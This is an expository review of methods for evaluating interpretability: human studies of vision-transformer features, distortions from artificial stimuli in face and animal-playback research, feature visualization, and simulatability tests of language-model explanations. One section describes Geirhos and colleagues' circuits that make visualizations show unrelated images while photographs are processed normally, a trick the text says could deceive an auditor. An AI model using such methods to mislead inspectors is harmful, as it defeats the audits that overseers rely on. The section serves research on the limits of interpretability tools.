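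Judges were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet the model came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Judges felt they understood its features, but they often could not locate them or describe them the same way as each other. The differences in confidence are small, only 0.07 points between DINOv2 and ViT-B, so the result mainly shows that confidence is a poor guide to which model is easier to interpret. Confidence can still be informative within a model. In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, judges who saw photographs were more often right when they were more confident, for almost all the models.

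This matters for studies that ask people only whether a feature makes sense to them. In a user study for *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether each feature was interpretable. This format has no wrong answers, so a feature that people confidently misunderstand counts as interpretable.

### Why some models are easier

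Colin and colleagues checked whether the more capable models were harder to interpret. They found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping the parts of an object. They conclude that the two properties are largely independent.

Six models are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation across six data points must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be statistically significant. The correlation between plausibility and performance was −0.77 for dividing images into regions and ranged from −0.48 to −0.60 for classification. These figures are compatible with no relationship, but also with a strong tendency for better models to be less interpretable.

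The best predictor was how compact a feature's active region is. For a heatmap with *n* pixels and heat values *x*, the measure is:

locality = (√*n* − Σ*x* / √Σ*x*²) / (√*n* − 1)

In a heatmap of 100 pixels, locality is 0.89 when four equally hot pixels are on a cold background, 0.56 when 25 are, and zero when the heat is uniform. The models' average locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Colin and colleagues explain that a compact region shows people something definite, such as an object part, whereas they have to guess what the parts of a diffuse region have in common.

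DINOv3 fits this explanation in part. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost nine points above DINOv2 on the clicking task. But its descriptions were hardly more plausible (0.260 against 0.259). Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on individual neurons, asking whether people found a neuron easier to interpret when its activation was concentrated in one part of the image. The correlations were weak, between −0.24 and 0.14 depending on the model. Both results may be right, since the two studies used different tasks and kinds of feature. But locality may also be a by-product of some other difference among the six models.

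A second predictor of interpretability was how closely a model's similarity scores match people's judgements for broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset, this agreement had a correlation of about 0.85 with all three measures. Agreement about finer differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict interpretability.

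### The heatmap as a criterion

A click counts as right if it lands where the heatmap is hot, but the heatmap is only an estimate of what activates the feature. Colin and colleagues therefore rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC. The hottest points of the new heatmaps nearly always fell in hot regions of the old ones, but every model's score still dropped by 6 to 14 points.

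The order also changed. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.71, which is not significant with six models. Colin and colleagues say the broad order survives, and DINOv2 and SigLIP remain at the bottom. But the claim that supervised models are easier to locate than all foundation models of the same size now rests on a narrow margin. Part of the drop may come from practice, because the judges learned about each feature from RISE heatmaps and may have picked up peculiarities of that method.

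An alternative is to use the feature's activations directly. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) did this in a small study of two features from a model that had processed photographs of birds. Participants saw five photographs, each divided into 16 squares marked with their activations, and described what the feature responded to. They then rated every square of ten new photographs as low, medium or high.

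Most of the 16 participants with usable answers recognized that one feature concerned branches and the other water. Predicting the activations was harder, and their ratings correlated with the true values at 0.51 on average for branches and 0.63 for water. A judge can therefore name a feature reasonably well but predict only part of its behaviour.

A vision transformer mixes information between patches, so a feature can be active at one patch because of something elsewhere in the image. The activation at that patch alone cannot show this influence, but a method like RISE can detect it by hiding parts of the image.

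### Scoring descriptions by machine

Plausibility is less closely tied to the model than localizability is, because CLIP compares the description with pictures without using the feature itself. If a feature responds to curved edges and the nine photographs that activate it most all show bananas, the description "bananas" will score well. The comparison also uses only the strongest activations, so it doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad.

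Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy and say there is no reliable way to test a free description directly against the models in their study. However, one could give new judges the description and ask them to predict activations from it, much as participants did in the study of branches and water.

CLIP is both the scorer and one of the six models, so its scores might favour some models over others. Colin and colleagues rescored all the descriptions with six other models that match images with text, and the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.70 to 0.91. ViT-B beat all four foundation models under every scorer, and SigLIP always came last, even when it was the scorer. Using whole photographs instead of small squares also made little difference. The comparison between models therefore looks fairly robust, but all these scorers would still give "bananas"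 a good score as a description of the curved edges.

Automatic measures of how interpretable a feature is can also give different results. Chiaburu and colleagues compared two scores meant to capture whether people would understand a feature. One measures how similar the feature's activating images are, and the other measures how well a language model can predict the feature's activations from a description. The scores did not correlate across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset.

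### One layer, and its place in the computation

Colin and colleagues tested features only from the end of each network, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues had sampled many layers. In the earlier study, a layer's position made little difference to interpretability for most models, but later layers were clearly easier to interpret in the two models trained with CLIP's method. CLIP might therefore rank lower for interpretability in a comparison that covered all layers.

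For other models, the last layer may be the wrong one to examine. Chiaburu and colleagues trained autoencoders on four layers of a DINO model and had a language model predict the features' activations. The predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.40 for the fifth layer and 0.35 for the last. This result comes from a single model and an automatic score, but it leaves open whether the DINO models would score as poorly in their middle layers as they do in their last.

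The features also depend on the autoencoder that extracts them. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random starting point, between 50% (for CLIP) and 84% of a model's original features had a close match in the new set. Restricting the analysis to matched features changed localizability by at most 3.3 points and left both supervised models ahead, so this instability does not explain the main result. However, it makes treating any one feature as a fixed part of the model risky.

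A feature may have little influence on what the model does even if judges locate and describe it perfectly. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of strongly activating images may not show that a feature has any influence. Colin and colleagues partly address this by selecting features that contribute to a prediction, but the prediction comes from a classifier they added themselves. To learn a feature's role in the model, researchers have to change its activation and record what happens to the output.

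## How artificial stimuli distort the measurement

Natural stimuli differ in many ways at once. Two photographs of angry people may differ in lighting, head angle and what the people are angry about, so if judges read one photograph differently from the other, the researcher cannot tell why. Artificial stimuli solve this problem because the researcher can change one property and hold the rest constant.

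*Rapid song divergence leads to discordance between genetic distance and phenotypic characters* shows how this works with sound. The researchers wanted to know whether birds of two African subspecies respond to differences in a song's frequency and rate, but field recordings also differ in background noise and the singer's motivation. The researchers therefore averaged the frequency and rate of 21 recordings from one subspecies and 10 from the other, and synthesized one song from each pair of averages. Any difference in how birds responded to the two songs then had to be caused by frequency or rate.

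This control has a price. An artificial stimulus can distort the measurement in four ways:

- It can exaggerate a property beyond what ordinary stimuli show.
- It can lack the context in which people or animals normally meet such a stimulus.
- It can be so unlike ordinary inputs that a person, animal or model processes it differently.
- It can be one of too few examples, so that its peculiarities pass for properties of the whole class.

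### Posed and spontaneous faces

Most studies of facial expressions use posed faces, and people recognize these much more easily than spontaneous ones. In *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020) report that agreement in earlier studies ranged from 15% to 65% for spontaneous expressions, while recognition rates for posed ones were typically 60% to 80%. They showed 124 people 162 clips from nine posed and five spontaneous databases. The judges identified the posed expressions more accurately and rated them as more intense but less natural.

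The databases also differ in their cameras and in the people they show, which could explain part of the gap. Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, avoided this problem by recording both kinds of expression from the same people in the same room. Forty Dutch and 39 Chinese volunteers first described times when they had felt each of eight emotions. They then posed each emotion as they would show it, without speaking, to someone they knew. Afterwards they picked the few seconds of each recording that best represented their expression.

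Across three studies, 2,408 judges watched these clips without sound and chose one of eight words, so chance accuracy was 12.5%.

| Study | Posed | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Dutch judges, Dutch faces | 32.5% | 18.7% |
| 2: Chinese judges, Chinese faces | 40.2% | 18.7% |
| 3: both groups, faces from their own culture | 33.6% | 24.3% |
| 3: both groups, faces from the other culture | 32.0% | 23.7% |

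The gap is smaller in the third study, probably because the researchers kept only clips that judges in the first two studies had recognized at above-chance rates. This excluded about 16% of the posed clips but 44% of the spontaneous ones, so the remaining spontaneous faces were unusually easy to read.

Posing also changed which emotions people recognized best. The next table shows the average of the published recognition rates for four negative emotions (anger, disgust, fear and sadness) and for four positive ones (joy, compassion, love and pride).

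| | Posed | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch study, negative emotions | 35% | 16% |
| Dutch study, positive emotions | 31% | 21% |
| Chinese study, negative emotions | 43% | 11% |
| Chinese study, positive emotions | 38% | 27% |

Judges recognized negative emotions better than positive ones only when the faces were posed. The third study found the same reversal, although the advantage for posed negative emotions was not significant when people judged faces from the other culture. A researcher who used only posed faces might conclude that people are especially good at reading threats and distress, and look for an evolutionary explanation of an effect that does not appear with spontaneous faces.

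Joy accounts for much of the reversal. The other three spontaneous positive emotions average 17% in both studies, which is hardly more than the negative emotions in the Dutch study but clearly above the 11% for negative emotions in the Chinese study. The Chinese judges recognized spontaneous disgust only 6% of the time and spontaneous anger 8%. Both rates are below chance, so the judges tended to see something else in these faces rather than just guessing.

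People who pose tend to make larger and more stereotyped movements, which is one likely reason for the gap between posed and spontaneous faces. Weak emotion may be another, as the Dutch volunteers rated the intensity of their feelings at 8.0 out of 10 for the original events but only 5.6 while retelling them.

Missing context probably contributes to the gap too. The volunteers made the posed faces to be understood without words, but the spontaneous faces accompanied a story that the judges could not hear. The silent clip is therefore a more artificial stimulus for the spontaneous faces than for the posed ones. The experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from the missing story.

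Judgements of a posed face are also scored against the emotion the poser was told to show, whereas judgements of a spontaneous face are scored against the emotion the volunteer was reliving. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that felt emotions may be harder to identify without context.

### Whale calls at the wrong volume and in the wrong place

A recording of a real animal's call is still an artificial stimulus, because the researcher decides how loudly, where and when to play it. Deecke (2006), in *Studying Marine Mammal Cognition in the Wild*, reviews 46 field studies that played sounds to whales, seals and other marine mammals. Two played the sounds of competing humpback whales to other humpbacks off Hawaii. In one, 55% of the whales approached rapidly, but only 8% did in the other, which played the sounds 8 decibels louder (about two and a half times the sound pressure). Deecke suggests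 the difference in volume may have changed how threatening the sounds seemed.

The study with louder playbacks also used feeding calls from Alaska, which drew more rapid approaches than any other sound. But humpbacks do not normally hear feeding calls on their Hawaiian breeding grounds, so the result does not show how they would respond to them in Alaska.

The distance at which a sound is played can also distort the measurement. Sperm whales can probably hear one another's clicks over many kilometres, so a whale normally hears a faint, degraded version long before the caller is close. Researchers who played such clicks as little as 50 metres from the nearest whale found no consistent response. The clicks may not carry the kind of message they were looking for, or the whales may not have responded consistently because a loud call with no fainter ones before it is unlike anything they normally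 encounter.

### One recording is not a call type

Suppose a researcher plays one recording of a killer whale to 100 seals, and most of them dive. The researcher can be confident that seals dive when they hear this recording, but not that they dive when they hear killer whales in general, because the seals may be reacting to a boat engine in the recording or to an unusually agitated whale. Treating the 100 trials as independent evidence about killer whale calls is called pseudoreplication. The same mistake occurs when a researcher tests one animal repeatedly and counts each trial as independent evidence about the species.

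The size of the error depends on how much responses vary between recordings. If the standard deviation is *d* between recordings and *e* between animals that hear the same recording, then for *r* recordings and *n* trials, each with a different animal:

standard error of the average response = √(*d*²/*r* + *e*²/*n*)

More trials shrink only the second term. In an invented example, seals stay underwater for some number of seconds after each call, *d* is 10 seconds and *e* is 20 seconds:

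| Recordings | Seals per recording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.2 seconds |
| 10 | 10 | 3.7 seconds |
| 100 | 1 | 2.2 seconds |

A researcher who used a single recording would see only the variation between seals and calculate a standard error of 2 seconds, about a fifth of the true value. Playing ten calls as a single sequence does not help, because one abnormal call could cause the entire response.

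Deecke found pseudoreplication in 25 of the 42 studies where it could be an issue, and cites an earlier survey that found it in 75% of playback studies on land animals. Most of the 17 studies without it had avoided it almost automatically. Eight tested whether mothers and young recognize each other's voices, which requires a different recording for each animal. Among studies of predators, wildlife management and the function of calls, only two avoided it. Deecke does not conclude that the pseudoreplicated results are wrong, but readers cannot tell which of them would hold for other recordings.

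A claim about begging calls in general has to hold across different recordings, but some researchers defend using only one. *Sex roles in nest keeping* used the calls of one brood of blue tits and gives two reasons. The first is that a single recording avoids variation between recordings. This is the weaker reason, because a general claim has to be tested against that variation. The second is that blue tit parents do not recognize their own brood by its calls, since they also feed chicks that researchers have swapped into their nest. This addresses the concern that parents might respond to whose chicks they hear, but not the possibility that this brood may have sounded unusually hungry.

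Averaging many recordings into one synthetic song removes the quirks of individual singers, but it can create a song that no bird sings. If some males sang two notes a second and others four, the average song would have three.

The same arithmetic applies to faces, images and text, but one stimulus is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. James Russell used a single photograph to show that the list of words can determine the majority response. He would have needed many photographs to estimate how often it does.

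### Images made to activate a feature

Researchers who study image models can use optimization to generate artificial stimuli from the model itself. One such stimulus is a feature visualization, an image synthesized to activate a feature strongly. The procedure usually starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, and adjusts every pixel in the direction that increases it. After many repetitions, the noise may come to resemble fur, wheels or eyes.

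Researchers hoped that these images would isolate what activates a feature better than photographs can. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much the images help people predict activations in Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet. Participants used strongly and weakly activating reference images to choose which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. The test used photographs because people who use an explanation want to understand how a model handles real inputs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later used the same task to compare nine models.

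The first experiment, with ten people, compared synthesized references with natural exemplars and with no references. The second, with 23 people, also varied the number and kind of references. The last column includes the correction for guessing.

| References | Correct answers | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized images, strong and weak | 82% | 64% |
| Natural exemplars, strong and weak | 92% | 84% |
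| One strongly activating synthesized image | 65% | 30% |
| One strongly activating natural exemplar | 73% | 46% |

Judges made mistakes 18% of the time with the synthesized images, against 8% with natural exemplars. When they were right, they were also less confident with the synthesized images and took about 3.7 seconds longer. The synthesized images still carried information, since people without references were close to the chance level of 50%. People familiar with such networks did not score significantly better than lay people. The results also changed little whether the researchers drew the features at random or used ones picked for being easy to interpret.

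When the references were natural exemplars, they and the correct answer were all photographs from the top of the same ranking. This gave natural exemplars an advantage, because a judge could match one beach scene to another without knowing whether the feature responds to sand, sea or sky. Judges could also succeed by elimination, using the weakly activating references. The experiment therefore shows that photographs are better for predicting which other photographs activate a feature, but it does not show that they are better for finding out why.

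### Covering part of a photograph

A follow-up addressed the question of causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that people who know what activates a feature should be able to predict what happens when someone hides part of an image. One trial worked as follows:

1. The judge saw nine reference images for a feature.
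2. Next to them was a new photograph that strongly activated the feature, along with two copies of it, each with a square covered.
3. In one copy, the square was where covering it reduced the activation most. In the other, it was where the activation stayed highest.
4. The judge chose the copy that activated the feature more.

If a feature responds to dogs' eyes, for example, covering the eyes should weaken its response more than covering an ear. Natural exemplars should do little to reveal this, since dogs' eyes nearly always appear with the rest of the face. A synthesized image showing only eyes should be much more useful.

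The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and also took the test themselves. Each recruit saw only one kind of reference. Accuracy was 60% with no references, 68% with synthesized images, and 66% to 67% with natural exemplars, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Synthesized images therefore had no substantial advantage over the other kinds of reference.

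People scored 60% without references, which shows how much they can achieve from general habits, such as assuming that the main object matters more than the sky. If 60% replaces the chance level in the correction for guessing, synthesized images score (0.68 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 20%, and the alternatives score 15% to 18%. People therefore learned little about causes from any of the references.

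Natural exemplars also lost the ten-point lead they had in the earlier experiment. That lead may have come largely from people matching whole scenes, which doesn't help when both options are copies of the same photograph. But the new task was also harder, and a hard task can hide real differences. Even the blurred photographs, which directly marked the important spot, did not raise the scores.

### Images tuned to human taste

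Images that maximize activation and nothing else often consist of fine, noise-like patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers therefore add constraints. In simplified form, they look for the image *x* that maximizes

*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where *a*(*x*) is the activation, *R*(*x*) is a penalty for unwanted properties such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ determines how much the penalty counts. The model determines *a*. The researchers choose *R* and λ, and they tend to keep the choices that produce images they can understand.

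*Feature Visualization*, an essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, describes two rounds of optimization in this practice. The computer adjusts the pixels to increase the activation, and researchers adjust the procedure to make the results more intelligible. If people then find the images meaningful, this is weak evidence that the model's features are meaningful, because earlier human judgements helped select the images.

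This effect can be strong. Suppose a feature corresponds to nothing people have a word for, and each setting of the procedure has a 10% chance of producing an image that happens to look like something. If a researcher tries 20 settings and the results are independent, the chance that at least one image looks meaningful is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In practice, researchers usually tune a method on many features at once, which limits this kind of luck, but the selection still favours images people can name.

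Posed faces have also been judged before the experiment begins. If an actor rehearses until the director sees anger, later judges who also see anger are partly repeating the director's judgement.

The objection applies to studies that ask people what an image looks like. It is weaker against experiments that check people's answers against a correct one. Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict activations on photographs, and an image tuned to look like a dog would not help them do that if the feature responded to cars.

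Newer methods bring the images closer to photographs. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, report that older methods produce repetitive patterns and artefacts on modern networks. Their method adjusts an image until its activations inside the network are distributed similarly to those from real photographs, rather than maximizing a feature's activation. For a feature inside the network, the photographs are cropped patches that activate it strongly. This makes the images easier to understand, but they can mislead in the same way as natural examples. If patches that show beaks also tend to show grass, the synthesized image may show grass too. To reduce this, the method gives more weight to activity that contributes to the feature.

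Realistic images can also hide a model's flaws. *Sparks of Explainability (2025)*, a work on explaining large vision models, notes that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal that a model relies on a misleading cue. For example, if a feature for boats responded to a fine ripple pattern in any setting, a realistic picture of a boat on water would hide the problem.

### When the model treats the image differently

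A feature visualization can also mislead because the model processes it differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed this by building networks in which the two come apart completely. Their starting point was a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image, and wired the units together roughly like this, where *k* is a very large number:

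B = max(0, D − *k*E)

C = max(0, F − *k*(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and the new unit A has the same activation as the feather unit. For a synthesized image, E is 0, so C is zero and A has the same activation as the doughnut unit. A visualization of A will therefore show a doughnut, even though A responds to feathers in real photographs. A small change to the circuit could make the visualization show the Mona Lisa instead.

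When Geirhos and colleagues did this to the entire last layer of Inception V1, its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needed no classifier, because synthesized images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units that stay inactive up to the highest activation photographs produce and dominate above it. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had almost the same visualization, while accuracy on photographs did not change.

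A company might use such a trick to deceive an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues say this may rarely be plausible, so they also examined networks that nobody had manipulated. If a visualization of "cat" shows what a network uses to recognize cats, it should activate similar units across the layers as photographs of cats do. As an upper limit, they measured the similarity in activity between two photographs of the same class, and they compared this with photographs of different classes. They found that the networks process visualizations largely along different paths from natural images.

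They also proved that feature visualization cannot be guaranteed to work on a network when nothing else is known about it, because the method looks for a maximum, and two functions can have the same maximum but differ everywhere else. Only strong assumptions about the network can rule this out.

The images are still useful despite these results. The 82% accuracy in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues shows that people can often learn something true about photographs from them, even if the network processes the two differently. Geirhos and colleagues themselves call visualizations useful, and in their conference slides for *Don't trust your eyes* they recommend using them to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm those hypotheses.

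### What natural stimuli cannot separate

Artificial stimuli are still useful because they can separate things that usually appear together in natural images. Suppose 980 of 1,000 photographs of dogs show both the eyes and the rest of the face. Only the other 20 can help determine which of the two activates a feature, and those may be unusual in other ways. A researcher who covers the eyes in 500 photographs and the muzzle in another 500 can settle the question much faster. Even the test that found no special benefit in synthesized images depended on artificial stimuli, since it used photographs partly covered by a grey square.

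Research on animal calls also needs artificial stimuli. Chestnut-crowned babblers, an Australian bird species, have a two-element flight call and a three-element prompt call, which they use at the nest. The calls share similar elements in different arrangements. *Experimental Evidence for Phonemic Contrasts in a Nonhuman Vocal System* reports an experiment in which researchers played natural versions of both calls and versions with elements switched between them. If birds respond the same way to a prompt call made from flight-call elements, they are responding to the arrangement rather than to subtle differences between the elements. Natural recordings could not show this, because babblers do not switch the elements themselves.

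Researchers who study language models face the same tradeoff when they remove a sentence from reasoning text or edit a question. They gain a clean comparison, but the altered text may be unlike anything the model would normally produce or receive.

### Many examples, natural controls and ordinary inputs

Researchers with too few examples can collect more from independent sources. For a call type, this means recording different animals in different places. For a feature, it means generating several visualizations from different random starting points, since a single image may show only one of the things that activate the feature. If a researcher has only a few stimuli, Deecke recommends averaging all the responses to each one and counting stimuli instead of trials. The example with 100 seals and ten recordings would then have ten data points.

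Comparing responses to natural and artificial versions of a stimulus shows whether the alteration itself changes the response. *Syntax-like Structures in Maternal Contact Calls of Chestnut-Crowned Babblers* describes a test in which researchers played natural and artificial versions of two call types five times each. They had assembled the artificial versions from elements of other calls. A comparison this small can reveal a large distortion, but finding no difference is weak evidence that the versions are equivalent.

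The control should share everything with the artificial stimulus except the property under study. In a playback experiment, this means the same loudspeaker, the same background noise and the same people nearby. For a photograph with a covered region, the control could be the same photograph with a square of the same size over an unimportant region. Without this control, researchers can't tell whether a drop in activation comes from hiding the region or from the square's sharp edges.

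Researchers can avoid exaggerated stimuli by limiting their intensity. Deecke advises researchers to measure the volume of their playbacks and keep it within the range that the animals produce. Similarly, a researcher could stop optimizing a visualization once it activates the feature as strongly as the photographs that activate it most. This limit would work against the trick with silent units, which works only above that level, but not against the circuit that recognizes synthesized images.

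Researchers can also test a conclusion from artificial stimuli on ordinary inputs. If a synthesized image suggests that a feature responds to dogs' eyes, judges can use this interpretation to predict activations on randomly drawn photographs. The experiments with synthesized references only partly did this, because their test photographs came from the extremes of the ranking or were altered copies of strongly activating images.

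## What readers can predict from a model's explanations and stated confidence

Language models give explanations and state their confidence in ordinary words, so readers can form opinions of both without a heatmap or synthesized image. But a reader can find an explanation convincing and still learn nothing about the model, so researchers test explanations much as they test interpretations of features, by asking judges to use the explanations to predict something that can be checked.

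### How a simulatability test works

A simulatability test of an explanation now usually runs as follows. The example comes from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*

1. The judge sees a question and the model's answer, such as "yes" to "Can eagles fly?"
2. The judge sees an altered question, such as "Can penguins fly?", and predicts the model's answer to it.
3. The judge reads the model's explanation of its first answer, such as "all birds can fly", and predicts again.
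4. The researcher puts the altered question to the model and scores both predictions against its answer.

Someone who has read that all birds can fly should predict "yes" for penguins, even though that answer is false.

The gain is the judges' accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the gain is 10 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also calculate a normalized gain by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible. In this example it is 10/40, or 25%, because accuracy could have risen by at most 40 points. The formula is the same as the correction for guessing, except that accuracy without the explanation replaces the chance level.

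Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two tests of this kind in 2017. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they already know the output and edit the input to change it. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still uses this version. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal instead edited the inputs and asked people to predict the new outputs, which is easier to do on a large scale. Chen and colleagues then applied the idea to free-text explanations that language models write.

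### Making sure the explanation is what helps

Earlier tests often let judges succeed for the wrong reasons. LIME, a method that lists the parts of an input that most influenced a prediction, also displays the predicted probability, so a judge can read off the output. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that people could not do well by giving the true answer. They also required people to make a prediction for every input, because otherwise a method whose explanations cover only a few easy cases would look better than it is.

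One experiment tested five explanation methods on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two classifiers, one that decided whether a film review was positive and another that decided whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. LIME raised their accuracy on the income task by 11 points, from an average of 71% without explanations. A method that compares each input with a similar known case raised their accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%.

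No other gain was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal grouped the same responses by task and again by type of test, which gives 20 comparisons for the five methods. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 20 would appear significant even if no explanation helped anyone, so two significant gains are modest evidence.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped with edited inputs, so asking people whether an explanation is good cannot replace testing whether it helps them predict what the model will do.

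### Convincing explanations and wrong predictions

Explanations from language models can also mislead readers about how the model will answer related questions. GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a sandwich with bacon) in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect another "yes" to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", but GPT-4 answered "no".

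To measure how often a model's answers match what its explanations imply, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten altered questions for each explanation. The original questions came from StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each altered question. When it did, the model gave that answer about 80% of the time. When the researchers made the model justify the answer it had not chosen, the figure fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect a bad explanation.

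People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Plausibility had almost no correlation with correct predictions (0.01), although different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

The 80% is hard to interpret on its own, because the study did not measure how well people predict the answers without an explanation. The figure also leaves out every altered question for which the explanation implied no answer.

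### Fifty questions altered in seven ways

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison. They recruited 28 volunteers, all students with good English, and used 50 StrategyQA questions with GPT-4's answers and explanations. Each question came with seven altered versions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 wrote one version each with few restrictions, and the other four followed fixed recipes:

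- A presupposition flip changes an assumption behind the question. One question asks whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the altered version supposes that someone has modified them to the size, shape and weight of pins.
- Lexical substitution replaces an important term, so that "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes a question about a sports car.
- Scalar adjustment makes a term such as a quantifier stronger or weaker, for example by changing "all birds" to "some birds".
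- Contextualization adds facts. "Is this animal a good pet?" might now specify that the animal is a large wild tiger.

In the first phase, participants predicted "yes" or "no", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a short reason. In the second phase they did the same, but were also shown GPT-4's explanation. They had no "cannot tell" option, so those who had no idea were instructed to guess and report the lowest confidence.

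The table gives their accuracy. The last column shows the accuracy a judge would get by always predicting that the model repeats its original answer, calculated from how often answers changed across the study's full set of questions.

| Alteration | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) | Always repeating the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 | 50% |
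| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 | 48% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 | 48% |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% | +4 | 47% |
| Contextualization | 76% | 82% | +6 | 65% |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% | +4 | 60% |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% | +2 | 60% |
| **Overall** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** | **+2.0** | |

Hong and Roth scored 100 cases for each alteration, so the overall gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Suppose, for illustration, that 42 predictions changed from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a difference at least this large would arise about 12% of the time. Hong and Roth caution that their study has little power to detect small effects.

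Confidence rose much more than accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38. The explanations thus made people feel they understood the model but hardly improved their predictions. Practice may account for part of both increases, since people always saw the explanations in the second phase.

### When people expect the same answer again

Participants' written reasons show that many expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer. This guess works well when the new question is nearly a paraphrase of the old one. People did best on the three alterations where the guess is most often right. Their scores on these were already high, so the explanations could improve them less.

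Presupposition flips were much harder. Without explanations people scored 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were often misled and not just unsure. The explanations helped little because they often did not address the condition that had changed. GPT-4's explanation for the bowling question includes the differences between Oscars and pins in shape, weight and purpose. The altered question removes the differences in shape and weight but leaves the difference in purpose, so the explanation supports either prediction.

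Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. They could also make predictions worse. One participant had predicted the model's answer correctly, then read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and switched to the wrong answer.

Hong and Roth counted how often two language models repeated the original answer when they took the same test as people, but did not count this for the people. The most useful cases are those where GPT-4's first answer was wrong, because a judge should be more willing to expect a different answer there. In these cases, explanations reduced repetition by 20 to 30 points on the altered questions that models had written. On the questions that followed recipes, the reduction was at most 15 points, and in one condition repetition rose slightly.

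### How the test itself changes the gain

The model judges gained far more than people did, by about 15 points for the stronger judge and 31 for the weaker one. Much of this difference arises because the model judges could decline to predict, and the main score counted declining as a wrong answer.

On GPT-3.5's altered questions, for example, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations mostly made the weaker judge answer more often. The judge made a prediction in 44% of cases without an explanation and 77% with one, and its overall accuracy rose from 36% to 66%. When it did make a prediction, it was right 81% of the time without an explanation and 85% with one. If coin tosses had replaced the missing predictions, its expected accuracy would have risen from 64% to 77%, less than half the published gain.

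How researchers alter the questions matters just as much, and the best choice depends on the judge. Contextualization produced the largest gain for people but very little for the stronger model judge, because the added facts already allowed that judge to predict the answers well without an explanation.

Mayne and colleagues describe three ways in which altered inputs can spoil the test:

- If only one property changes at a time, the test cannot show whether the explanation covers how properties work together.
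- Random or careless edits can produce inputs that make no sense, such as a medically impossible patient.
- If the new question is too distant, the judge needs knowledge that the explanation does not supply. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea. To predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the judge has to know what weight it assigns to the bill.

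To avoid these problems, Mayne and colleagues paired real records that differ in at most two properties, such as two patients who differ only in age. They collected 7,000 pairs from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models, standing in for human judges, predicted the outputs of 18 models. Explanations raised the judges' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The human gain in Hong and Roth's study, normalized the same way, is about 5%, but the two studies differ in their judges, models and questions.

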